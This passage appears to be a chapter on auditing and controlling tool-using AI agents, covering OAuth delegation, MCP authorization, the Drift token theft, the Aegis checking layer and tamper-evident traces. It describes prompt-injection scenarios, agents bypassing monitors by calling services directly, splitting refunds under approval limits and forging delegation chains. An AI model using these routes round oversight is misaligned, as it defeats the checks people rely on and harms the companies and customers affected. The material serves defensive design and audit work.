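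An agent that calls a tool with a shared service credential, as the furniture company's orchestrator does, is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a warehouse worker who is allowed to see only delivery addresses asks the assistant whether a customer can afford a large order. The orchestrator queries the database under its own account and returns the credit note. The database would have refused the same query from the worker, but its log shows only a valid query from the orchestrator.

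Agents add a complication, because their instructions don't always come from the person who started them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, arrange the parties in five layers of authority:

| Layer | Who or what | In the furniture company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | Employee, customer |
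| 1 | Operator or deployer | The company |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent | Office assistant |
| 3 | Sub-agents | A specialised agent that the assistant calls |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | Database, mail service, calendar |

Authority should start with a person and narrow as it passes down. But an email inbox, in layer 4, contains text written by outsiders. If an agent obeys an instruction an outsider hid in an email, the outsider acts with the authority of the person in layer 0. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where information came from. A sound decision about a tool call needs both, but OAuth mainly describes delegation.

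### Tokens, scope and audience

Suppose Maria, an employee, wants the office assistant to manage her calendar. If she gave it her password, it could do anything she can. With OAuth, the assistant instead sends her browser to an authorization server, which issues credentials for the calendar. She logs in there and approves the access the assistant requested. The server then gives the assistant an access token, a string that it attaches to each request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The assistant may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

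A token's scope lists the kinds of action it permits, such as `calendar.read` or `calendar.write`. Its audience is the service that should accept it. If the payroll service checks the audience, it will reject Maria's calendar token even if the same authorization server issues tokens for both services.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client inside the AI application sends requests to an MCP server, the software that offers a tool. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires the server to reject any token issued for another service. If a token's scope is too narrow for a request, the server should reply with the scope required, and the client can then ask for it.

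These rules don't cover every MCP server, because authorization is optional in the protocol. Servers that communicate with the client through a local channel should instead take credentials from the machine's environment. An agent that can read the machine's settings and files may find those credentials, as the PocketOS agent found its token.

### Why an MCP server must not forward a token

Many MCP servers are intermediaries. A server that offers calendar functions may receive Maria's request and then call a calendar service run by another company. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing along the token that arrived with her request, though that would be the simplest design. It requires a separate token, issued by the calendar service's own authorization server.

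Forwarding a token works only if the calendar accepts a token meant for another service, which defeats the audience check. Someone who stole the token from one service could then use it at others. A client with a token that the calendar accepts could also bypass the MCP server and any limits it places on requests.

Forwarding also damages the records. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, an MCP server may be unable to read a token from another issuer, in which case it cannot tell its clients apart. The downstream service's log may show requests as coming from a source other than the server that forwarded them. If the MCP server changed Maria's request or added one of its own, the calendar's log might still list only Maria and the assistant. An auditor relying on that log would have no reason to ask the MCP server's operator for its records.

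The rule doesn't specify whose authority the new token represents. If the MCP server uses one account for all its customers, the calendar's log correctly names the server but not Maria, and the confused deputy problem has moved one hop down the chain.

Shared identity can also undermine consent. Some MCP servers use a single client ID at an outside service for every application that calls them. Once Maria has approved that ID, the service may skip the consent screen when a second, malicious application uses the same server. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires such servers to keep their own list of the applications each user has approved. An auditor would need this list, because the outside service's records show only that Maria approved the server.

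The specification's ban on token passthrough can be hard to comply with. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue filed on the code-hosting site GitLab, describes a server that forwards clients' tokens to the services behind it and lists several problems with making the server obtain its own tokens. This is only one project, so it does not show how common the practice is.

The July 2026 version of MCP made six changes to authorization. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that none introduces a new concept. The changes mostly clarify which authorization server a client is dealing with and which credentials belong to that server. The same release removed the protocol's session identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now includes the client's name and version, but an auditor who grouped requests by session will need another identifier.

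### Token exchange, hop by hop

OAuth token exchange, an extension defined in RFC 8693, can keep Maria's name in the chain without forwarding her token. A component gives the authorization server a subject token, which represents the person it is acting for, and optionally an actor token, which identifies the acting component. The server checks the tokens and issues a new one. Its `sub` field names the person, and its `act` field names the current actor, with earlier actors nested inside.

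Suppose Maria asks the assistant to move Thursday's supplier meeting. The orchestrator passes the job to another firm's scheduling agent, which calls the calendar service.

| Hop | Audience | `sub` | `act` | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to orchestrator | Orchestrator | Maria | None | `calendar.read`, `calendar.write` |
| Orchestrator to scheduling agent | Scheduling agent | Maria | Orchestrator | `calendar.write` |
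| Scheduling agent to calendar | Calendar service | Maria | Scheduling agent, with the orchestrator nested inside | `calendar.write` |

Before the second hop, the orchestrator presents Maria's token and its own credential, and asks for a narrower scope. Before the third, the scheduling agent presents the token it has just received and its own credential. The calendar service receives a token with these contents:

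```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "scope": "calendar.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduling-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the most recent one, so the token records that the scheduling agent is acting for Maria and that the orchestrator acted before it.

If the agent moves the wrong meeting, what an auditor can learn depends on which credential it used:

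| Credential | Entry in the calendar's log | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's shared account | "Meeting moved by orchestrator" | Any user of the assistant could have asked for this |
| Maria's own token, forwarded | "Meeting moved by Maria" | Maria moved it herself |
| Exchanged token | "Meeting moved for Maria by scheduling agent, through orchestrator" | The scheduling agent acted with Maria's authority |

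The last entry exists only if the scheduling agent identifies itself in the exchange and the calendar service copies the actor fields into its log. A token issued without an actor might name only Maria.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 analysis written for the standard's maintainers, quotes the standard's rule for access decisions. Services must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The calendar can therefore refuse the scheduling agent, but it shouldn't refuse a request because the orchestrator appears in the request's history.

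An auditor would still care about that history, and it may be wrong. According to the analysis, a dishonest agent in the middle of a chain could obtain a properly signed token that describes a delegation that never happened. Its unnamed author used AI tools to prepare it, so it carries less weight than a reviewed paper. Still, it makes sense for auditors to follow its main suggestion and compare the chain in the token with a separate record of each delegation, kept by the authorization server. A field called `may_act`, which lists who may exchange a token, would also help unless an attacker controls one of the listed agents.

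### Proposed standards for agent identity

Several engineers have proposed stronger rules to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path. They define six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. Partial disclosure is commercially useful because a full chain would show the calendar service which other suppliers the furniture company uses. But an auditor who received only part of the chain would have to get the rest from somebody.

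*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that every common type of OAuth token describe actors in the same way. At present, a chain may lose its meaning when one company's token becomes the basis for another's. The proposal also includes a field for the type of actor, which would let a service distinguish an agent from the person whose authority it uses. Railway's audit log had no category for an agent.

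Both proposals are internet drafts rather than finished standards, and they lapse unless their authors renew them. McGuinness's April draft was set to expire on 1 November 2026, and the June draft by Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. Prasad and colleagues had addressed their April version to a different IETF working group. A company that builds on either draft now may have to change its software later.

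MCP has not settled the matter either. In August 2026 its maintainers acknowledged that its authorization is built around a person approving access in a browser. An agent that works overnight, or passes part of a job to a sub-agent, has nobody at the browser. The maintainers plan to define how agents identify themselves and delegate authority, partly through token exchange. According to the roadmap's November update (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the working group for this is still forming, the next release has moved from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

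An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which is already stable, lets a company's administrators approve an agent's access to a tool in advance, so that employees don't have to approve each connection. Auth0, which sells identity software, presents this as a solution to "consent fatigue". The extension should also give an auditor one place to find out which agents the company has approved for which tools. But an administrator's general approval is not evidence that Maria wanted a particular meeting moved.

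### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent for websites. Its business customers connected it to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025 a thief used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the connected accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's threat researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and CyberScoop quotes one of the researchers, Austin Larsen, giving the same figure. It does not show how many of those organisations lost data.

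Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. The thief exported large volumes of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The problem was that hundreds of organisations had given one supplier standing access to their records. Nothing in the report suggests that Drift's AI model chose any of the thief's actions.

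Salesforce received valid tokens, used at the service for which they were issued, so they would have passed an audience check. *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025), from the security company Rapid7, explains that such tokens give access without a password or the second login step that many companies require. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that stolen tokens produce requests that "appear legitimate", as happened here. An actor field naming Drift would also have looked correct, because the thief was using Drift's access.

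Each affected customer could look for the theft in its own Salesforce logs. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to check the Drift connection's logins and activity, and the records of the queries it had run. The thief had deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived. Customers had connected Drift so that it could read their data, so log entries showing it doing that were weak evidence of theft. The network addresses, some of which belonged to the anonymity network Tor, and the names the thief's software used to identify itself were better clues. Google published a list of both on 26 August, eight days after the last date it gives for the theft.

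These logs also did not give customers the exact queries, so Google told them to open a support case with Salesforce to get them. A customer that examined only its Salesforce logs could have missed other damage. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

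No customer could tell from its own logs that hundreds of others were affected too. Salesforce hosted all the affected Salesforce accounts, and Salesloft held the Drift tokens, so both were better placed to see the pattern and stop it. On 20 August they revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce. Before then, a customer with a reason to disconnect Drift from its own account could have done so.

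A narrower scope would have reduced what each token exposed. Short-lived access tokens would probably have helped less, because the thief also had refresh tokens. MCP's maintainers are working on a stronger measure, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which a client proves with each request that it holds a secret key linked to the token, so a copied token is useless without the key. DPoP might have prevented the thief from using the stolen tokens if Salesloft had kept the keys somewhere the thief could not reach, but a thief who took both the tokens and the keys would still have looked like Drift.

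### What a correct chain leaves out

Even when nobody has stolen a token, an accurate chain shows only whose authority an agent used. Suppose Maria tells the assistant to "clear my Thursday afternoon". She wants it to decline her invitations, but the scheduling agent cancels a supplier meeting for all twelve invitees. The token permits changes to the calendar, and the log correctly records that the agent acted for Maria. An auditor would need her original words to see the mistake, and even those might be ambiguous.

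Hardy's capabilities would be narrower than `calendar.write`, which lets the agent choose among all of Maria's meetings. A capability for one meeting would both identify that meeting and permit the change. But somebody has to select the meeting before the agent can receive a token for it, and finding the right meeting is often part of the job.

The chain also does not show why the agent acted. If the supplier's invitation contained a hidden instruction to cancel the meeting, the token would have the same subject and actors as if Maria had asked for the cancellation herself. Surapani and colleagues' provenance graph is meant to record that reason.

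Actions that are each permitted can also add up to a result that nobody approved. Suppose the furniture company requires a manager's approval for refunds above €100 per customer. An agent gives one customer fifteen refunds of €90, or €1,350 in total. A service that checks each amount separately will accept all fifteen, and every log entry will have a valid token and a correct chain. Surapani and colleagues call limits on such combinations "aggregation bounds" and consider them one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

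A single payment service could enforce the limit by keeping a running total for each customer. But if the agent splits the money between card, vouchers and store credit, and a different company runs each system, no company sees the total. An auditor could search all three logs for refunds made on Maria's behalf if the companies identify her in the same way. But the tokens in this example would not show which refunds belonged to the same task.

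## Aegis and similar systems: checking every tool call at one point

In the refund example, each payment system approved its own share and no company saw the total. A company can instead send every tool call through a single checking layer before the call takes effect. Security engineers call the underlying principle complete mediation, which means that a system checks every access to every protected object and doesn't assume that an earlier permission still holds. Surapani and colleagues credit the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and restate it for agents as a requirement that, in every state the system can reach, no tool call may take effect without passing an enforcement point. A layer that an agent can bypass doesn't meet this requirement, even if its rules are good.

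### From tool call to decision

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, present an open-source layer of this kind. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. Someone has hidden an instruction in the feedback, and the model responds with a database query that reads the table of users and then deletes the audit log. Ordinary monitoring software would record the query only after the agent had tried to run it. Aegis is meant to stop it first, in six steps:

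1. A small library inside the agent's program watches the model's replies. When a reply contains a tool call, the library pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server.
2. The server collects all the text in the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is more than it can read, it treats the call as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns, which cover known attack techniques, sensitive files and personal data. The text counts for more than the tool's name, so an attacker can't get a dangerous command through by giving it a harmless label.
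4. It applies the company's own rules.
5. It allows calls of low or medium risk, blocks those that break a rule and holds high-risk calls for a person, who has five minutes to decide.
6. It signs a record of the decision and chains it to the previous one.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an October 2026 design for a similar layer, treats a list of permitted tools as necessary but not sufficient, because the server also has to read the arguments. For example, the command `scale(deployment, 0)` uses an ordinary tool for changing how many copies of a program are running, but the zero shuts the program down.

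Reading the arguments doesn't reveal every problem either. Aegis's patterns for personal data match recognisable formats such as card numbers. A sentence about a customer's late payments has no such format, so the patterns could not distinguish the furniture company's leaking email from a harmless one. The company would have to anticipate the problem and write its own rule for it.

### What the Aegis tests measured

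In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had put together, including 11 that inserted commands into database queries and 11 that tried to override the model's instructions. It raised six false alarms on 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the median added delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes at least a second to answer, so users would hardly notice the delay, although a server in another data centre would add some network delay.

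At 10,000 calls a day, a 1.2% rate means 120 false alarms. Reviewing them at one minute each would take two hours, spread across the day because each held call needs an answer within five minutes. If Aegis also caught one real attack that day, only one alert in 121 would be genuine, and a reviewer could easily approve it with the rest. The rate is also uncertain, since six false alarms in 500 calls are compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.5% and 2.6%, or about 50 to 260 false alarms a day.

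All six false alarms were legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. A company whose agents mostly query databases would probably see more false alarms. Yuan and colleagues suggest adjusting the rule for particular tools. That would reduce the false alarms, but a broad exemption for the database tool would remove the check where this attack is most likely.

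The researchers picked the 48 attacks from known techniques and also wrote the patterns, so the perfect score shows only that Aegis recognises the techniques it was designed for. Even with a random sample of real attacks, 48 successes out of 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. The test doesn't measure how Aegis performs when an attacker studies the patterns and tries something else, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new variants.

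Yuan and colleagues list 14 agent frameworks that are compatible with Aegis, but they do not report attack results for each one. Nian and colleagues blur the distinction between compatibility and testing when they write that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks "across 14 supported agent frameworks". They also use Aegis as the working example for their claim that auditable agents are technically feasible. Aojie Yuan and Yue Zhao co-wrote both papers. Nian and colleagues disclose that all their evidence comes from tools they helped to develop, and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. Nobody outside the group seems to have published a test of Aegis.

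### Results from other systems

Tests of comparable systems give less clear-cut results, which also come mostly from the systems' own developers. One, Agent-Sentry, learns which sequences of actions are normal and flags departures from them. According to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), it stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks in two public benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs finish.

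Aegis's false-alarm rate of 1.2% is per call, while Agent-Sentry's 4.9% is per run, and a run can contain many calls. If a task takes 20 calls and errors are independent, a rate of 1.2% per call interrupts about 21% of tasks (1 − 0.988²⁰). A per-call rate can therefore make a checking layer look less disruptive than it is. This does not show that Agent-Sentry is better, because the two systems were tested on different workloads.

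A pattern filter's score also depends heavily on the test cases. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a filter that caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts on its own, so the system passes the remaining calls to a language model for a second check. Prompts are not tool calls, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 48 out of 48, but it makes a perfect score seem less typical.

A system can also compare each call with the task instead of looking for known attacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) proposes making a plan from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan, and a slower reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. This could in principle catch an improper action that contains no suspicious text.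 Its weakness is that the plan has to anticipate what the task will require.

Sequences of calls remain hard to check. Aegis applies its rules to one call at a time, apart from a limit of 100 calls a minute per agent, so it would let through fifteen refunds of €90. *AgentTrust* (2026) adds detectors for seven multi-step attacks, but says its tests could not measure how much they contributed because each test case contained only one action.

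Surapani and colleagues observe that studies almost always omit the rate at which a system refuses legitimate actions. That rate matters because a system that refused everything would stop every attack. Aegis's tests are better than most in this respect. Delay is a smaller concern, even for slower products. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds for a similar check developed at his own company.

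### Which calls never reach the check

A company can put the check in the agent framework (the software that runs the agent), in a network gateway, or at the tool. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check closer to the data is harder to bypass but has less information about the task than one closer to the model.

They illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a hidden instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to send the email.

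| Where the check is | What it can use to judge the email | Which calls never reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The user's request and, if the framework tracks it, the fact that the address came from an invitation | Calls made outside the framework, such as those from a program the agent runs or from a sub-agent on other software |
| Network gateway | A valid credential and an outside recipient | Connections that take another route, and actions on the agent's own machine |
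| Tool or service | The credential, the recipient and the text | None, if the service itself checks; if only the tool does, any call made directly to the service |

Only the framework check can detect that the user never asked for an email. Without that information, the gateway must either block all outside email or let this message through. If a message bypasses both the framework and the gateway, only the email service can block it.

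The main way an agent can bypass a check is by calling a service directly. An agent that can run programs and read a credential doesn't need the tool the company gave it. Aegis has this weakness because its library runs inside the agent's program, even though a server makes the decision. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not cover calls made outside the software it monitors. It might have held the PocketOS agent's request, which appeared openly in a command. If a program had made the same request internally, Aegis would have received only the instruction to run that program, and its log would not have included the request.

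Many agent projects leave this route open. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of such projects, found that 17% ran tools directly on the host machine without isolation and another 45% only put them in a separate process. It also found that 40% kept no audit trail, so a direct call might leave no record on the agent's side.

A company can close the route by configuring its network so that outgoing traffic has to pass through the gateway. It can also keep credentials in the gateway, out of the agent's reach, so that the agent can't authenticate a direct call. *AgentBouncer* (2026) instead works at a lower level than the framework. While a tool runs, it intercepts the tool's requests to the operating system and the network, and allows or denies each one based on the tool's description and the model's last message. It can therefore catch what a program does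 after it starts, at least on the machine where AgentBouncer is installed.

Surapani and colleagues also apply their requirements to three broader arrangements. In the first, a Model Context Protocol server checks the token and scope of each request but has no rules about arguments or earlier steps. In the second, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, every call passes through Amazon's permission system. Surapani and colleagues accept this as complete mediation at the permission system's level of detail, although the system identifies the agent's service role and not the person behind the request. In the third, a hypothetical workflow between two companies, each company checks its own calls and the two make no shared decision.

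In the two-company case, the furniture company can require its own agents to use a gateway, but it can't impose one on the scheduling firm. A central gateway can therefore remove control fragmentation inside a company and still leave it between companies.

### When the gateway is the weak point

If every call has to pass through one gateway, a failure there affects every agent. The company has to decide in advance whether calls should then stop or go through unchecked. An attacker could also provoke so many borderline calls that the gateway or its human reviewers can't keep up, which Surapani and colleagues call a denial-of-authorization attack. A gateway that holds the credentials for every service is a valuable target. Its log may be one too if it records each call's full arguments and output, as Aegis's does, because these can include customer data.

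In March 2026 an attacker compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to OpenAI, Anthropic and other model providers. Companies use it mainly for model calls, but it occupies a central position similar to that of a gateway that checks tool calls. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at 95 million in the preceding month.

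Soon afterwards, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that at 10:39 UTC on 24 March a malicious version appeared on PyPI, the public store from which developers install Python software, and that a second followed shortly. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes. If downloads were spread evenly over the month, about 88,000 would fall within 40 minutes. That is not a count of victims, because many systems install fixed older versions and some install the same package repeatedly.

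Several outside sources confirm the compromise. The company that first reported it to PyPI found that the malicious release stole credentials and spread through clusters of servers, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A vulnerability database entry, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), cites code in the gateway's server file as evidence of the compromise in one of the two versions.

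The attack apparently began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. On the day of the attack, Willison (2026) judged that an earlier compromise of Trivy had probably exposed the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. LiteLLM said its official Docker image, a ready-made installation of the gateway, was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its dependencies, according to a university notice, METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company released a clean version on 30 March, using a rebuilt process with isolated environments and stronger checks.

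Better rules inside the gateway would not have helped, because the malicious code ran as part of the gateway. Yuan and colleagues assume that Aegis's own library and server are trustworthy, so their tests do not cover such an attack. Adding layers helps only if the layers do not share a weak component. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes three layers of checks, the second of which is meant to catch tool calls that bypass the first. The second and third layers both rely on LiteLLM. There is no evidence that the March attack affected ElephantBroker, but a malicious version of LiteLLM could have disabled both layers.

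### The case for keeping components separate

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, October 2026) instead deliberately divides control into ten responsibilities, each with a clear owner. The orchestrator may decide that an action should happen, but a separate component decides whether to permit it and carries it out. Another component establishes who the user is. The owner of a protected resource keeps the final check on it, and repeats the check at the time of the action if the task was delayed, because the user's rights may have changed.

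The design was tested on an agent that analyses an investment fund's carbon emissions and checks proposed trades against the fund's limits. The model chose the steps, but ordinary software did the calculations and enforced the limits, which no request could change. When a trade broke two limits, the system held it until someone approved an exception. It refused approval from the portfolio manager, who lacked the right to give it, and from a person who had that right but had submitted the trade. It accepted approval from a compliance officer. In this design, an attacker who controlled only the orchestrator could propose a bad trade but could not approve the exception, whereas an attacker who controlled a gateway with everyone's credentials might be able to do both.

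A drawback of this division is the number of messages it requires between components. A question about the carbon intensity of four shareholdings took 27, counting requests and replies separately. Across seven questions, the number ranged from 5, for a question the agent declined, to 41. Yu and colleagues warn that physically separating components adds interfaces, delay and new ways to fail. If each message had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a question that took 27 messages would run into a failure about one time in 37.

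They therefore recommend physical separation only where components need different credentials, levels of trust, capacity or update schedules. Other components can share a location if each keeps its own owner and enforcement point. They also caution that a division of responsibilities becomes a security boundary only when credentials, privileges and the effects of a failure are separate too. Ten components that all run under one administrator account would offer little protection against someone who stole that account.

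The evidence for this design is weaker than the argument for it. Yu and colleagues built a prototype around their own boundaries and then confirmed that the boundaries held. They acknowledge that this does not show the design is better than any other. The prototype was not connected to a trading system, so it recorded the trades it approved without executing them.

The two approaches can be combined. Even in the divided design, every trade passes through one check, at the component that would carry it out. A company could use a gateway for rules that apply to all its agents and still require its payment service or database to independently allow or refuse consequential actions. Surapani and colleagues recommend this kind of layering because no single position has both full knowledge of the task and control over the resource. With this layering, the gateway should hold only the credentials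 it needs, and none that would let it approve its own exceptions.

Layering also leaves an auditor with several logs. In Yu and colleagues' prototype, each component recorded its own exchanges under a shared identifier, but no component combined those records into one account.

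## Shared traces and tamper-evident logs: joining records across components

Distributed tracing automatically joins records, a task that Yu and colleagues' prototype left to an auditor. Engineers mostly use it to find the slow or failing step in a website built from many services, but it can also link records from different components of a composed AI system. Stopping someone from editing the records afterwards requires different techniques.

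### Trace IDs, spans and parent links

In distributed tracing, each component writes a record called a span for each step it performs, such as a database query. The component where a task begins creates a random trace ID, and every later component copies it into its own spans. Each span also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, which is the span for the step that called it. Software can collect all the spans with the same trace ID and arrange them as a tree.

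Components from different suppliers need a common way to pass these identifiers on. The usual one is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a line called `traceparent` that travels with each request:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The line contains a version number, the trace ID, the ID of the caller's span, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the step. A component that receives this line keeps the trace ID and records the caller's span as the parent of its own. It then replaces the caller's span ID with its own before sending further requests. A component that receives no such line starts a new trace.

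The flag exists because recording every request can be too expensive, so many companies record only a sample. If five components each independently record a random 10% of requests, only one request in 100,000 (0.1⁵) will have a complete trace. If they all follow the caller's flag, one in ten will. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation, partly because a faulty or malicious caller could set it on every request. One in ten is still far too few for an audit, so a company should record every consequential tool call.

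### One change, three versions of the log

Suppose Maria and her colleague Tom at the furniture company each ask the office assistant, at almost the same moment, to correct a customer's address. A sofa later goes to the wrong house, and an auditor wants to know how the address in record 4417 changed. Five log entries relate to the change. The last two columns show the trace, span and parent IDs, shortened for readability.

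| Component | Time | Entry | Complete trace | Gateway drops the trace ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 10:02:01 | Maria started a task | 7c, a1, none | 7c, a1, none |
| Model | 10:02:03 | Returned a tool call | 7c, b2, a1 | 7c, b2, a1 |
| Gateway | 10:02:04 | Allowed `change_address` | 7c, c3, a1 | 7c, c3, a1 |
| Tool | 10:02:04 | Ran `change_address` | 7c, d4, c3 | 9f, d4, none |
| Database | 10:02:05 | Changed the address in record 4417 | 7c, e5, d4 | 9f, e5, d4 |

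Tom's task left five similar entries within the same few seconds, ending with a change to a different record. Without shared identifiers, the auditor has only the first three columns for both tasks. Either employee's task could have led to the change in record 4417, and the auditor can't tell which from the times because the components' clocks may differ by a second or more.

With a complete trace, the auditor starts at the database entry and follows the parent links from e5 to d4, c3 and a1, which is Maria's task. This path includes the gateway's decision, so the auditor also knows which check applied to this change.

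In the last version, the gateway records the trace ID but forwards the call without it, so the tool starts a new trace. The auditor can connect Maria to an allowed call, and a tool call to the changed record, but can't connect the allowed call to the tool call. Tom's trace breaks at the same place, so the auditor has two first halves and two second halves and can't tell from the traces which belong together. Each second half also looks like a complete trace that began at the tool, so someone who received only that half might not notice that anything was missing.

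| Can the auditor tell... | No shared IDs | Complete trace | Gateway drops the ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the record changed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which tool call changed it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which gateway decision applied? | No | Yes | No |
| Whose task led to the change? | No | Yes | No |
| Whether Maria asked for this address? | No | No | No |

A missing record is easier to detect when components pass the identifiers on. If the tool had done so but written no entry of its own, the database entry would list d4 as its parent, but no log would contain an entry for d4. The auditor would know that a step had not been recorded.

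The parent links show which component called which, but not why. In the complete trace, the gateway's parent is the orchestrator because the orchestrator sent the call. The model chose to change the address, but it only returned text. If the orchestrator had consulted the model five times before sending the call, the tree would not show which answer led to the change. Nian and colleagues make the general point that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on.

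### What OpenTelemetry records about an agent

The components' logs also need common field names so that software can compare them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tracing tools many companies use, is developing a set for AI systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists standard operations such as invoking an agent, running a tool and retrieving data. An agent's span can include its name and version, the conversation it belongs to, the number of tokens used, and the reason the model stopped. Separate fields record the model requested and the model that answered, which would help an auditor who suspects that a supplier switched versions.

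A company can record part of a shared trace without its model supplier's help. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes the model's step as a call from the client's side, so the orchestrator can write the span itself. The record contains only what the orchestrator sent and received.

The agent's standing instructions and the messages it received are "opt-in", so the software records them only if someone switches them on. A default trace may therefore show that an agent ran and changed an address, but not what anyone had told it to do. Leaving this text out protects private data but deprives the auditor of useful evidence, as Chen and colleagues' experiment showed.

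The April 2026 version of the agent conventions marked only general fields, such as error type and server address, as stable. The fields specific to generative AI had the status "Development", so their names and structure could still change. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for making them stable. By mid-2026 the conventions had moved to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

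OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing tracing tools not to change the version they use by default. That keeps customers' dashboards working, but two components in the same system may use different names for the same fact. An auditor's software would have to translate between them.

### How MCP carries the trace ID

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a fixed place for the trace ID. Its *Overview* (2026) reserves `traceparent` and two related names in the metadata attached to each message. The maintainers had worried that developers would otherwise choose different names. Their MCP proposal gives the example of a developer who adds a prefix to `traceparent`, so the next component doesn't recognise it and the trace breaks.

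The same release removed session identifiers, which makes the trace ID more valuable. MCP messages still carry a request ID, but it is a poor substitute. A client may reuse a request ID after receiving the response. If the connection breaks before the response arrives, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the client to resend the request under a new ID, so one intended action can appear under two IDs.

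The protocol does not require anyone to send a trace ID, however. The format rules apply only if one is present. Support in actual software is mixed:

- Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the official library for the Ruby programming language passes incoming trace IDs through unchanged, but the developer has to connect them to a tracing tool.
- Langfuse, which makes such a tool, says that an MCP client and server produce separate traces by default.
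- Newer versions of the `mcp` library for Python pass the ID on by themselves, according to the documentation of the agent framework Strands Agents.
- IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes a gateway that forwards the ID on connections it does not pool for reuse.

A company can test whether its traces are complete by running a harmless task through every component and checking that all the entries have the same trace ID. The protocol version alone doesn't guarantee that they are complete.

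### Hash chains, signatures and outside copies

A complete trace is still weak evidence if someone can edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

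hᵢ = H(eᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ∥ joins two pieces of text. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the common hash function SHA-256. Because the first entry has no previous hash, the prototype uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead.

Suppose the furniture company's log contains three entries about a refund, and an employee later changes "refuses" to "approves" in the second entry. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

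| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
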